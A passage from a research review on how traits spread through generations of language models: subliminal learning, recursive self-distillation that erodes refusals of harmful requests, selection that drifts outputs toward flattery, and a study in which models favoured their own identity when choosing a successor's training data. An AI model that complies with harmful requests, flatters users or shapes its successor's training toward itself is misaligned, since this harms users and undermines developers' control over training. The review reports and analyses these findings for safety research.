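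More passes over the same lists did not have this effect. Students of higher rank that trained 40 times on 10,000 lists still fell short of those that trained twice on 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but that with more lists, learning the tendency that produced them becomes simpler. They reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the figures reflect favourable settings rather than what developers should usually expect.

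Low-rank training therefore makes transfer much easier but is not necessary. A chain that uses full fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might lose the preference at the first step, while one with a very large synthetic corpus might keep it. Vo and colleagues tested neither case, because their chains used only low-rank training. In a one-step check with larger adapters, the teachers mentioned the trait in most of their number replies. The filter removed those replies, and the students hardly mentioned owls.

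### Different starting weights

Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argues that they must. On this view, a preference shifts the numbers a model generates in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from those shifts.

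In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that this requirement is too strict. The study used small models deliberately pretrained with different starting weights, data or both. Control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical gain in those runs over the student's matched control.

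| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares were well above chance, so transfer between different models does occur, though it is usually far weaker than transfer within the same model. Some of the largest gains between Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. A trait passed on only through numbers should therefore be more likely to fade when a developer changes the base model.

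The contrast was smaller when students wrote ordinary text and adjusted their own probabilities to match a teacher's, instead of training on the teacher's chosen words. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from another model transmitted more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. The signal was less hidden, since the student could learn from the probability of "bear" even where the text contained no animals. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer.

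### Evidence that a reader cannot see

In Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, data are evidence about the teacher's hypothesis even if they make no sense to a human reader. Suppose a neutral model writes every number from 0 to 999 equally often, and an owl-loving model writes 417 a tenth more often. In 10,000 lists of eight numbers, the owl-loving model should write 417 about 88 times instead of 80. A count of 88 favours the owl-loving model by only about 1.5 to 1. Ten numbers with the same excess together favour it by 48 to 1, and thirty by more than 100,000 to 1.

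A student can use this evidence only if its own weights connect those numbers with owls, which explains why transfer works best between copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues' model could learn from the numbers without recognising them because gradient descent uses the connection in the weights even if the model can't describe it.

Tang and colleagues tested how much of the transfer number frequencies alone could produce. They generated lists of random numbers with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists, ignoring the order and the prompts. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the order or the match with the prompt seems to matter more in those models.

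*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes preliminary work that changed models' favourite animals without any teacher. Long and Paulo trained the models on uniformly random numbers and left selected numbers out of the training calculation. The numbers that worked best to leave out differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe.

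The bottleneck between two generations can therefore be wider than the visible content suggests. A developer who removes every sentence about a trait may leave thousands of small statistical clues to it, and more synthetic data from the same teacher adds more. In a chain of similar models, these clues could slow the return to the prior on subjects the training text never mentions.

It is less certain whether models can pass on complex values this way. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues considered the traits they tested simplistic. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the effect to learned abilities and to backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

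A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each teacher's data changed a student's probability of naming 30 colours, animals or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. They studied only one round of training, so it is unclear whether such shifts would add up or cancel out over a chain of models.

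## Refusals that weaken under repeated self-distillation

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait that its teacher already has. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge From Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, report that models can also develop a trait they did not show at first. They repeatedly trained models on the models' own answers to harmful requests. The first answers were refusals or safe alternatives, but after several rounds the models complied with most harmful requests.

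### A model that is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees an extra cue. The cue might be a worked solution, an instruction or a user's comment. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a request, either with the cue in view (as the teacher) or without it (as the student).
2. For every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher.
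3. The updated model takes over both roles.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) points out that the teacher and student share all their weights, so the whole training signal comes from the cue. Without the cue, their probabilities would be identical.

Developers have good reasons to use self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, raised a model's accuracy on medical questions from 31 to 44 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 24 per cent. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained models to behave as if a prompt such as "always sad" were present. They then gave the trained model the same prompt and repeated the training, which, as they intended, made the behaviour stronger than the prompt originally had. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found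 that a similar loop strengthened something nobody had asked for.

### What happened to the refusals

The main experiments used two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful requests. At the start, Qwen3 refused nearly all of them in one line. Phi-4 more often suggested something harmless instead, and a few of its answers came close to engaging with the request. The cue was "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on 440 other harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used another model to judge whether each answer complied.

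When the teacher wrote the answers with "Excellent" in view, compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4. "I like Owls" raised compliance to as much as 89 per cent in Phi-4. The effect was generally smaller when the student wrote the answers. "Excellent" then led to compliance of 47 to 57 per cent, although Qwen3 still reached 73 per cent with "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

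This took little training. Qwen3 reached its 97 per cent after 120 updates, or six passes through the 20 requests, and Phi-4 reached its peak after 80 updates. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers reported the pass with the highest misalignment scores among those with few broken answers. With longer training, the models eventually repeated the cue or wrote nonsense. At the reported stage, they still did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would not have noticed the change.

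The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, a smaller model instructed to accept refusals. In one version, the user stated a harmless preference before the answer, such as liking clear explanations, and Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64 per cent. In the other, the user praised each answer, and compliance rose to as much as 55 per cent.

In this method, praise only changes what the teacher reads before it scores the student's answer. It is not a reward, so praising refusals could still weaken them. A model that has just been thanked for a refusal may be less likely to start its next message with the same apology, and the student would learn that difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their simulated user praised whatever the model wrote, so it would also have praised harmful answers once they appeared.

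Training weakened refusals even when only some of the requests were harmful. The table shows compliance after training with "Excellent" on 20 requests, a mix of harmful ones and harmless ones such as a question about leap years.

| Harmful requests out of 20 | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
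| 15 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Each result comes from a single training run, and the learning rates varied, so small differences between rows mean little. The only drop, to 14 per cent, may also be atypical.

The results are less clear when the training data contains no harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that randomly chosen harmless requests did not weaken refusals in preliminary tests, but they give no figures. Specially chosen harmless requests raised compliance with harmful requests to between 53 and 83 per cent. Even the harmless requests that the researchers expected to be least risky raised Phi-4's compliance from 26 to about 50 per cent, while Qwen3's fell slightly. Random harmless data may therefore be safer for some models than for others.

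A model that stops refusing does not always give useful help. In one of the runs on specially chosen harmless requests, Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53 per cent, but its score on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark that grades how harmful the answers are, did not rise significantly. In the runs with the highest compliance, both measures rose sharply.

### Why the chain does not return to a prior

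This loop is a continued chain, so it lacks the fixed prior that the convergence theorem requires. The cue also makes the teacher differ from the student in every round, often in the same direction. Nothing in the training refers back to the original model, so the shifted model from one round becomes the baseline for the next, much as in continued DPO.

Suppose a model opens 1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with something other than an apology, and the cue multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.3. If the original model remains the teacher, the student can only learn to match it, at 1.3 per cent. If the student matches its teacher in every round and then replaces it, the odds after n rounds are:

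odds = initial odds × 1.3ⁿ

The share of answers without an apology is then 12 per cent after ten rounds, 66 per cent after 20 and 96 per cent after 30. The example shows why it matters whether the teacher changes between rounds, although real training takes smaller and less regular steps, and the cue's effect would change during training.

To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher, and compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 answers lowered compliance slightly. Therefore, neither the safe answers nor a single fixed cue raised compliance on its own.

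The same kind of loop can amplify other habits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave the teacher solutions to mathematics problems. With a full solution, a model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 without one. Students learned to sound just as sure without the solution, and their accuracy on new problems often fell. Answers became shorter and less accurate when the teacher was gradually updated to follow the student than when it stayed fixed.

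Freezing the teacher between updates can help, but not always for long. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on chemistry questions. When the teacher changed at every step, the answers had grown out of control by the tenth. Updating the teacher every 50 steps gave the best result over 100 steps, but a longer run collapsed at step 189, after an update had copied an already drifting student into the teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes two ways to keep training stable: freezing the teacher or changing it more slowly than the student. The loop in which refusals weakened used neither method.

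### A small shift in the first few words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes how the teacher begins an answer, and that repeated training amplifies this change. They compared each model's token probabilities with those of the original model. The difference grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens.

Earlier, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training also changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the harmful requests they tested. When they made the model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2 per cent. A model that rarely opens with a refusal may therefore comply even if training has hardly changed what it would write after an apology.

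Before training, however, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" left compliance unchanged or reduced it, so the loop can't simply have magnified an initial increase. Perhaps the cue first replaced the usual apology with a friendlier opening that still led to a refusal, and compliance rose only once the apology had become rare. The control cue would have the opposite effect, because it makes the usual refusal more likely. This would fit the results, but the measurements show only where the model changed, not whether the change in the opening caused the rest.

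An existing technique could help test whether the opening words of a response explain why refusals weaken. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that students sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teachers had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss mostly removed the problem. If refusals still weakened with those tokens left out, the opening words could not be the whole explanation.

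The hypothesis might also explain why larger models changed more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. Compliance rose more in the larger models, and by 64 percentage points in the largest. They argue that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives the student more to learn. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise found that self-distillation's advantage over a standard alternative was greater in larger Qwen3 models. But the smaller models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

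### An older disposition or a side effect?

A model learns from a vast amount of text in pretraining and from far less in safety training. Refusals might therefore be shallow, so that further training easily weakens them and an older tendency to comply returns. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the main case for this view in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the pretraining data and a soft one for the safety data. Pulling on the pair stretches the soft spring far more, and further training should likewise have the most effect on what the model learned from the smaller dataset. In their experiments, fine-tuned models tended to return towards their pretrained behaviour, and larger models did so more strongly.

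The size trend in self-distillation and the concentration of change in the first few tokens both fit this view. The control experiments fit it less well. If refusals gave way whenever training continued, compliance should also have risen with a frozen teacher or the control cue, and it did not. Those runs may have reinforced refusals directly, so they don't rule out a weaker pull towards compliance, but they show that such a pull was not enough by itself to raise compliance.

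Self-distillation can also strengthen refusals. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), the teacher saw a harmful request in plain form, while the student saw a version disguised to get past its safeguards. The student learned to refuse the disguised version too, and could return to refusing after it had started to comply. Whether self-distillation weakens or strengthens refusals seems to depend on what the teacher sees.

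Other kinds of training don't all change models in the same direction either. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with the original. Misalignment rose on average in many categories, but the versions often differed from each other by more than the average rise. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers to related inputs, using 108 models with deliberately planted misbehaviour, and the effects also varied widely.

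Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a theory that explains reversals without a special pull towards pretraining. In their equations, strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models both become easier to reverse, especially when their answers vary little. Qwen3's nearly identical refusals would make it a good candidate for such a reversal, though the theory concerns ordinary fine-tuning rather than self-distillation. Huang and colleagues also found that models whose safety training had weakened relearned it faster than they had first learned it, so some of the original training had evidently survived the change in behaviour.

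A pretrained model also probably doesn't have one older disposition to return to. The Llama model in the experiment by Qi and colleagues complied or refused depending on its first words. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found the same kind of dependence and linked the different openings to different types of training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that developers can also improve the tendencies a model has before any safety training by adding suitable synthetic text to pretraining.

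The evidence therefore suggests that the drift was a side effect of the method. The cue and the moving teacher pushed the models away from their usual refusals, and pretraining may help to explain why they then complied instead of refusing in different words. To test whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour, researchers would need to check whether their answers became more like those of their pretrained versions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured only the distance from the safety-trained starting point. If a pretrained Qwen3 complied with far fewer than 97 per cent of the requests, the loop would have made the model more compliant than it was before safety training.

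## When someone chooses which outputs are passed on

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that no one selects which outputs are passed on, but users, developers and AI judges all select what language models learn from. In Guo and colleagues' ten-generation experiment, a quality filter changed what the text was like by the end. In Ren and colleagues' DPO loop, the judge's instructions affected how long the answers grew. If selection is strong enough, a chain can move far from its learners' prior and end with whatever the selector rewards.

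### Retraining on the outputs people pick

The image generator Midjourney shows users four versions of each picture, and they can enlarge the one they like. The training dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users chose this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the outputs people pick from its latest version.

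In their model, every output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. A person who sees several candidates picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If there are many candidates, one round of picking and retraining has this effect:

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r over all outputs

Suppose users ask a model to assess their business plans. At first, 10 per cent of its answers are flattering, 30 per cent balanced and 60 per cent blunt. Let e^r be 2 for flattering answers, 1.5 for balanced ones and 1 for blunt ones.

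| Round | Flattering | Balanced | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| 10 | 85% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Balanced answers spread for the first few rounds because users pick them more often than blunt ones, but flattering answers then replace them. This happens even though nobody in the example wants a model that only flatters, because users pick a flattering answer somewhat more often than a balanced one and retraining compounds the difference.

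Ferbach and colleagues proved that when people choose which outputs are passed on, the chain always converges to the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model could produce. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to one another. The result therefore still depends on the first model, because people can only choose among answers that a model produces.

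Flattery grows more slowly when users choose between fewer candidates. If they compare only two answers at a time, it rises to 12.4 per cent in the first round instead of 16. With many candidates, t rounds give the same result as a single round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn approval while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. The matching penalty has a strength of 1/t, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty. Training on the answers people kept can therefore optimise a model for their preferences even if the developer never measures them.

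### What reference data changes

The outcome is less extreme if some of each round's training data comes from a fixed source, such as human writing or the first model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for where the chain settles when preferences stay fixed and people choose among many candidates. The table applies it to the business plans, with the original mix of answers as the reference data.

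| Reference data in each round | Flattering | Balanced | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

A small amount of reference data keeps any kind of answer from disappearing, but keeping the proportions close to the original ones takes a large amount.

Ferbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In one experiment, an image classifier stood in for the user and favoured pictures that it classified as planes. Within ten rounds of retraining, the model produced almost only planes. In another, the classifier favoured any picture that it could classify confidently. Although this rule didn't favour a particular object, some kinds spread at the expense of others, presumably because they were easier to classify. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs,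 the ten kinds stayed roughly equally common and the classifier's confidence still rose.

These calculations assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so they leave out the learner's prior, which can act much like reference data. Suppose a learner is trained on m picked answers and its prior carries as much weight as k extra examples. Its estimate of the rate of flattery is then a weighted average of the rate in those answers and the rate expected under its prior, with the prior's share being k / (m + k). If m is 90, k is 10 and the prior matches the original mix, flattery settles at about 77 per cent, ignoring chance variation.

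In a chain of sampling learners, widening the bottleneck so that each generation learns from more data slows the drift. It does not change where the drift ends unless someone selects the data, in which case more data also moves the end point away from the prior and towards what the selector rewards. A developer who trains each generation on a larger set of users' favourite answers therefore gives those users more control over the result.

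### Selection by deployment

Selection can happen without anyone organising it, because people post answers that worked for them and developers train the next model on text collected from the web. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) imitated this loop with Qwen3-4B and three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind, and a program kept only the correct solutions. The researchers then trained the model further on the best solutions from all generations so far.

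After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block puzzles as at the start, and five times as many puzzles about planning the work of Mars rovers. Selection accounted for most of the gain. The number of block puzzles solved rose from 52 to 154 when the checking program selected the solutions used for training, but only to 79 when the model trained on all its attempts, right or wrong. For the last generation, the selected training set contained 356 solutions, compared with 4,017 attempts in the unselected set.

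Corrêa and colleagues proved that training only on accepted answers pushes a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. They warn that a reward nobody wrote down could work against safety training. Their experiment did not test this, because it used a program that accepted only correct plans. Real users may also share an answer because it is funny, outrageous or on their side of an argument.

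### A developer and the public choose in turn

Developers and users both select outputs, and they may want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a developer picks outputs to train the next model, the public picks from what that model produces, and the public's picks are added to the pool the developer chooses from next.

| Favourite outputs of the two sides | What survives |
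|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they have in common |
| Entirely different | Among the developer's favourites, those the public likes best |

When the developer and the public share favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear. In simulations, this happened fastest when the two agreed completely. When they have no favourites in common, the developer decides which outputs are available and the public chooses from those.

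Falahati and colleagues also proved that if the two sides' favourites differ, a loop of this kind cannot have all three of the following properties:

- **Variety.** Outputs that only one side counts among its favourites survive, for both sides.
- **Equal influence.** Swapping the two sides' preferences would not change the result.
- **Independence from the starting point.** Any two first models lead to the same result, provided that both can produce every output.

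They conclude that designers must decide which property to give up, but their other results suggest that designers have less choice than that. Whenever the favourites differ, outputs that only the public favours die out, so variety is lost whatever happens to the other two properties. A designer could not restore variety by giving one side more power.

The proofs make the idealised assumptions that people choose according to the formula Ferbach and colleagues used, each model exactly reproduces the selected data, preferences never change, and the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the total. The last assumption has the largest effect on the variety of outputs. If a fixed share of reference data enters every round, every output in that data survives, and the result depends on the reference data rather than on the first model.

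The developer's advantage also depends on how the two selections combine. Suppose that an output reaches the next model only if both sides pick it, and that both choose among many candidates. Each output's share is then multiplied by both sides' e^r, so it doesn't matter which side chooses first. Suppose the developer's favourite has an e^r of 2 for the developer and 1 for the public, the public's favourite has 1 for the developer and 2 for the public, and a compromise has 1.8 for both. The products are 2, 2 and 3.24. If all three start out equally common, the compromise makes up 98 per cent of outputs after ten rounds. In the loop that Falahati and colleagues analysed, it would vanish instead.

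Their experiment with GPT-2 does not show which description is better. The public preferred sentences of five or six words, and the sentences ended up around four words long. The paper gives the developer's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four words could be either a compromise or the developer's preferred length.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the result by Ferbach and colleagues to raters with different preferences, and finds that average reward still rises from round to round. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train partly on each other's outputs. If users of the first model select more of its training data, its outputs change. This changes what the second model learns, and then what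 the first model learns from the second. This feedback can cancel the users' influence or reverse it, in which case more selection makes the first model fit their preferences less well.

### When models change what people prefer

The selectors' preferences, treated as fixed so far, may change. People who use a model every day may come to share some of its views, then reward later models for expressing them.

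Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can entrench beliefs and values until the alternatives almost disappear. Their mathematical model has one language model and a group of users all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes observations and reports an overall belief to the language model, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Like the jurors in Navarro and colleagues' example, the users count the same evidence twice, because the result partly repeats their own reports. They then report greater confidence and receive that confidence back in the next round.

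Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much the model and its users trust each other. Let a be the weight the model gives to each user's belief and b the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With n users, the group reaches the truth if n × a × b is at most 1. Above 1, it is certain not to reach the truth, and in simulations the users became confident in a false answer. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 cross this threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross it.

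In a simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano then played 100 people with opinions on topics such as population decline, as well as an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended close together near one extreme. However, because the same model played everyone, the group may have drifted towards GPT-4.1-Nano's own leaning, as texts do in prompt chains. The simulation cannot separate the effect of that leaning from the effect of the feedback.

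Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had on a website offering access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

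Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different kinds of requests. They also did not examine whether the new versions had absorbed users' earlier opinions, the half of the loop that matters most for the values of later models.

In the model that Wei and colleagues published in October 2026, users pick outputs each round according to their current preferences, the developer retrains on the picks, and the users' preferences shift slightly towards the retrained model's average output. Without reference data, any output can take over permanently if it starts out common enough and close enough to what users already like, as long as no other output has exactly the same features. Two chains with the same users and method can therefore end in different places if they start differently. With enough reference data, all chains reach the same end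 point.

The proof requires a very high share of reference data. The exact share depends on τ, a number that sets how sharply users distinguish between outputs. When τ is 1, the guarantee applies only if more than 99.7 per cent of the training data is reference data. When τ is 5, the value used in the experiments, selected outputs must make up less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues describe these limits as worst cases, and far less reference data was enough in practice. When real photographs made up 90 per cent of the training data in each round, their image model kept producing all ten kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, whether the simulated users started out preferring planes or cats. With no real photographs, planes rose from about 10 per cent of the pictures to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds when users started out preferring planes, and cats came to dominate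 when users started out preferring cats.

The main experiments reveal little about changing preferences, because the simulated users moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, their original preference still had about 82 per cent of the weight, so fixed preferences would have produced nearly the same takeover. How quickly real users' values move towards a model's has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

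### AI judges in the loop

Developers often leave the selection to another model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a judge that accepts an output only if it is close enough to what the judge believes. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the chain ends at the centre of the judge's beliefs. Making the judge stricter changes only how fast the chain gets there.

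Early rounds of filtered retraining can look very successful. An image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds until its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on 60,000. But unless the judge is unbiased, the gains eventually stop and may reverse.

Suppose the ideal answer to a medical question contains one warning, and a judge accepts anything from one to three. If the model's answers vary around one, the judge rejects more of them for having too few warnings than for having too many, so the accepted answers contain slightly more warnings on average. Repeatedly retraining the model on the accepted answers moves it towards two, the middle of the range.

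In the long run, a judge that ranks answers can push a trait to the limit of what the model can produce, because it keeps rewarding whichever answer has the most of that trait. A judge that accepts only answers between a lower and an upper limit draws the trait towards the middle of that range. For a trait such as flattery, where a moderate amount may be harmless, the judge with limits looks safer, provided they are well placed.

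Judges also have preferences unrelated to quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias, the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. In a loop, a judge with this bias could pull other models towards its own style and opinions. If the developer uses the newest model as the judge in each generation, the standard changes along with the model it is meant to check.

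### Models that choose a successor's training data

A model that helps build its successor might also decide what the successor learns from. In October 2026, Hao and Ho tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* by giving models different ideas of what they are. They fine-tuned five open models to say that "I" refers to the model's weights, the current running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The training examples contained only statements about identity, and another model checked that none expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

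The researchers then asked each model to prepare training data for a successor. The data came in six equal groups, each written by assistants with a different idea of what they were. The model could keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the total, which would make the successor more likely to adopt that group's idea.

| Idea of "I" | Raised its own group | Kept groups equal | Raised another group |
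|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Running process | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Model family | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Goal | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Preferences | 67% | 9% | 24% |

Models varied widely around these averages. Versions of gpt-oss-120b raised their own group in 22 to 47 per cent of answers, while versions of Muse-Glimmer-30B did so in 82 to 100 per cent. The original models also had preferences, and three of the five most often raised the group that defined identity by goals.

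If real models made such choices, selection would be strong. Raising a group's share from a sixth to a half multiplies its odds by five in one step, whereas users in the business-plan example doubled the odds of flattery relative to bluntness. A successor that adopted the favoured idea might favour it again when choosing outputs itself.

The experiment has several limitations. No model controlled any real training data, and no successor was trained on its choices. Each model answered by choosing from a list in a single message. Hao and Ho also trained every version with only one random seed. Finally, the scenario removed the usual reasons for restraint. The model was free to decide and was told that every mixture would lead to equal performance, so it could favour its own group without disobeying anyone or reducing performance.

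The motive is also unclear. A model that has just learned from 1,200 examples that "I" means its weights may pick that group because it regards the description as correct, not because it wants to continue. Hao and Ho tried to separate these explanations with another scenario, in which a model could give its successor its own goal, preferences or family membership, or different ones. Models trained to identify with one of these kept it for the successor in 94 to 98 per cent of answers. But the original models, without this training, kept their own preferences equally often. When the researchers asked three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated system, the trained versions mostly kept that system's characteristics too. A general reluctance to change existing settings could explain much of this.

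The ideas Hao and Ho implanted were also about identity, not how to treat people. To test whether values spread this way, researchers could have models with different moral leanings select from real training data, then train successors on the selections and repeat the process for several generations. They would need a control chain in which a model without those leanings made the selections.

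## Fresh human data, new base models and successive releases

In most of the chains described so far, each model learned only from its predecessor's output. A developer preparing a new release usually also adds newly collected human writing, often pretrains a new base model, and changes the training methods and the policies the model should follow. Any of these can change where a trait ends up.

### What human text protects

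Early studies of model collapse mostly replaced all the training text with new model output in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier text. In each generation they pretrained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. The models' errors on unseen stories grew from one generation to the next when new output replaced the old text, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old text.

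Models still got worse, though more slowly, when a fully synthetic training set grew to the same size, so the larger amount of text doesn't explain why accumulating data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Each generation adds less error than the last, in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to less than 1.65. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error.

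GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the language experiment contained no human text. The experiment shows that keeping the first dataset preserves its contents, whoever wrote them. Keeping a first dataset full of flattery would presumably preserve the flattery too.

How much human text a chain needs depends on what threatens the content. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares fresh data to immigrants who bring lost gene variants back into a small population. Variety here means the chance that two randomly chosen samples differ. If m human samples enter each generation and make up a small minority of the training set, the share of the original variety that survives is about:

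2m / (2m + 1)

One human sample per generation therefore keeps two thirds of the variety, and ten keep 95 per cent, however much synthetic text is mixed in. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more human samples. If an item occurs once in 10,000 human samples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of containing it. The fresh text also has to cover the right subject. In one of Gilestro's simulations, human data about a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7 per cent. A developer who wanted to preserve minority views on euthanasia would presumably need new human writing on that subject.

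The formula covers only losses by chance. The share of human text matters as well as the amount when there is a consistent bias. Gilestro's image network, which favoured common content, needed about 10 per cent real data to keep its variety, compared with 5 per cent for a model that copied exactly.

### Fresh text in reset and continued chains

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compared reset and continued chains at several shares of fresh text. OPT-125m, a small model, learned which of 50 cities each of 2,000 fictional people lived in. In each generation, the previous model wrote part of the training text. The rest was fresh text stating where people currently lived, which a program generated from templates as a stand-in for human writing. In some chains nobody moved, and in others up to 40 per cent moved between generations. The table gives averages for generations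 6 to 10.

| Fresh text | Chain | Correct, nobody moves | Correct, 40% move | Outdated answers, 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reset | 11% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | Continued | 36% | 9% | 20% |
| 30% | Reset | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% | Continued | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| 50% | Reset | 32% | 23% | 7% |
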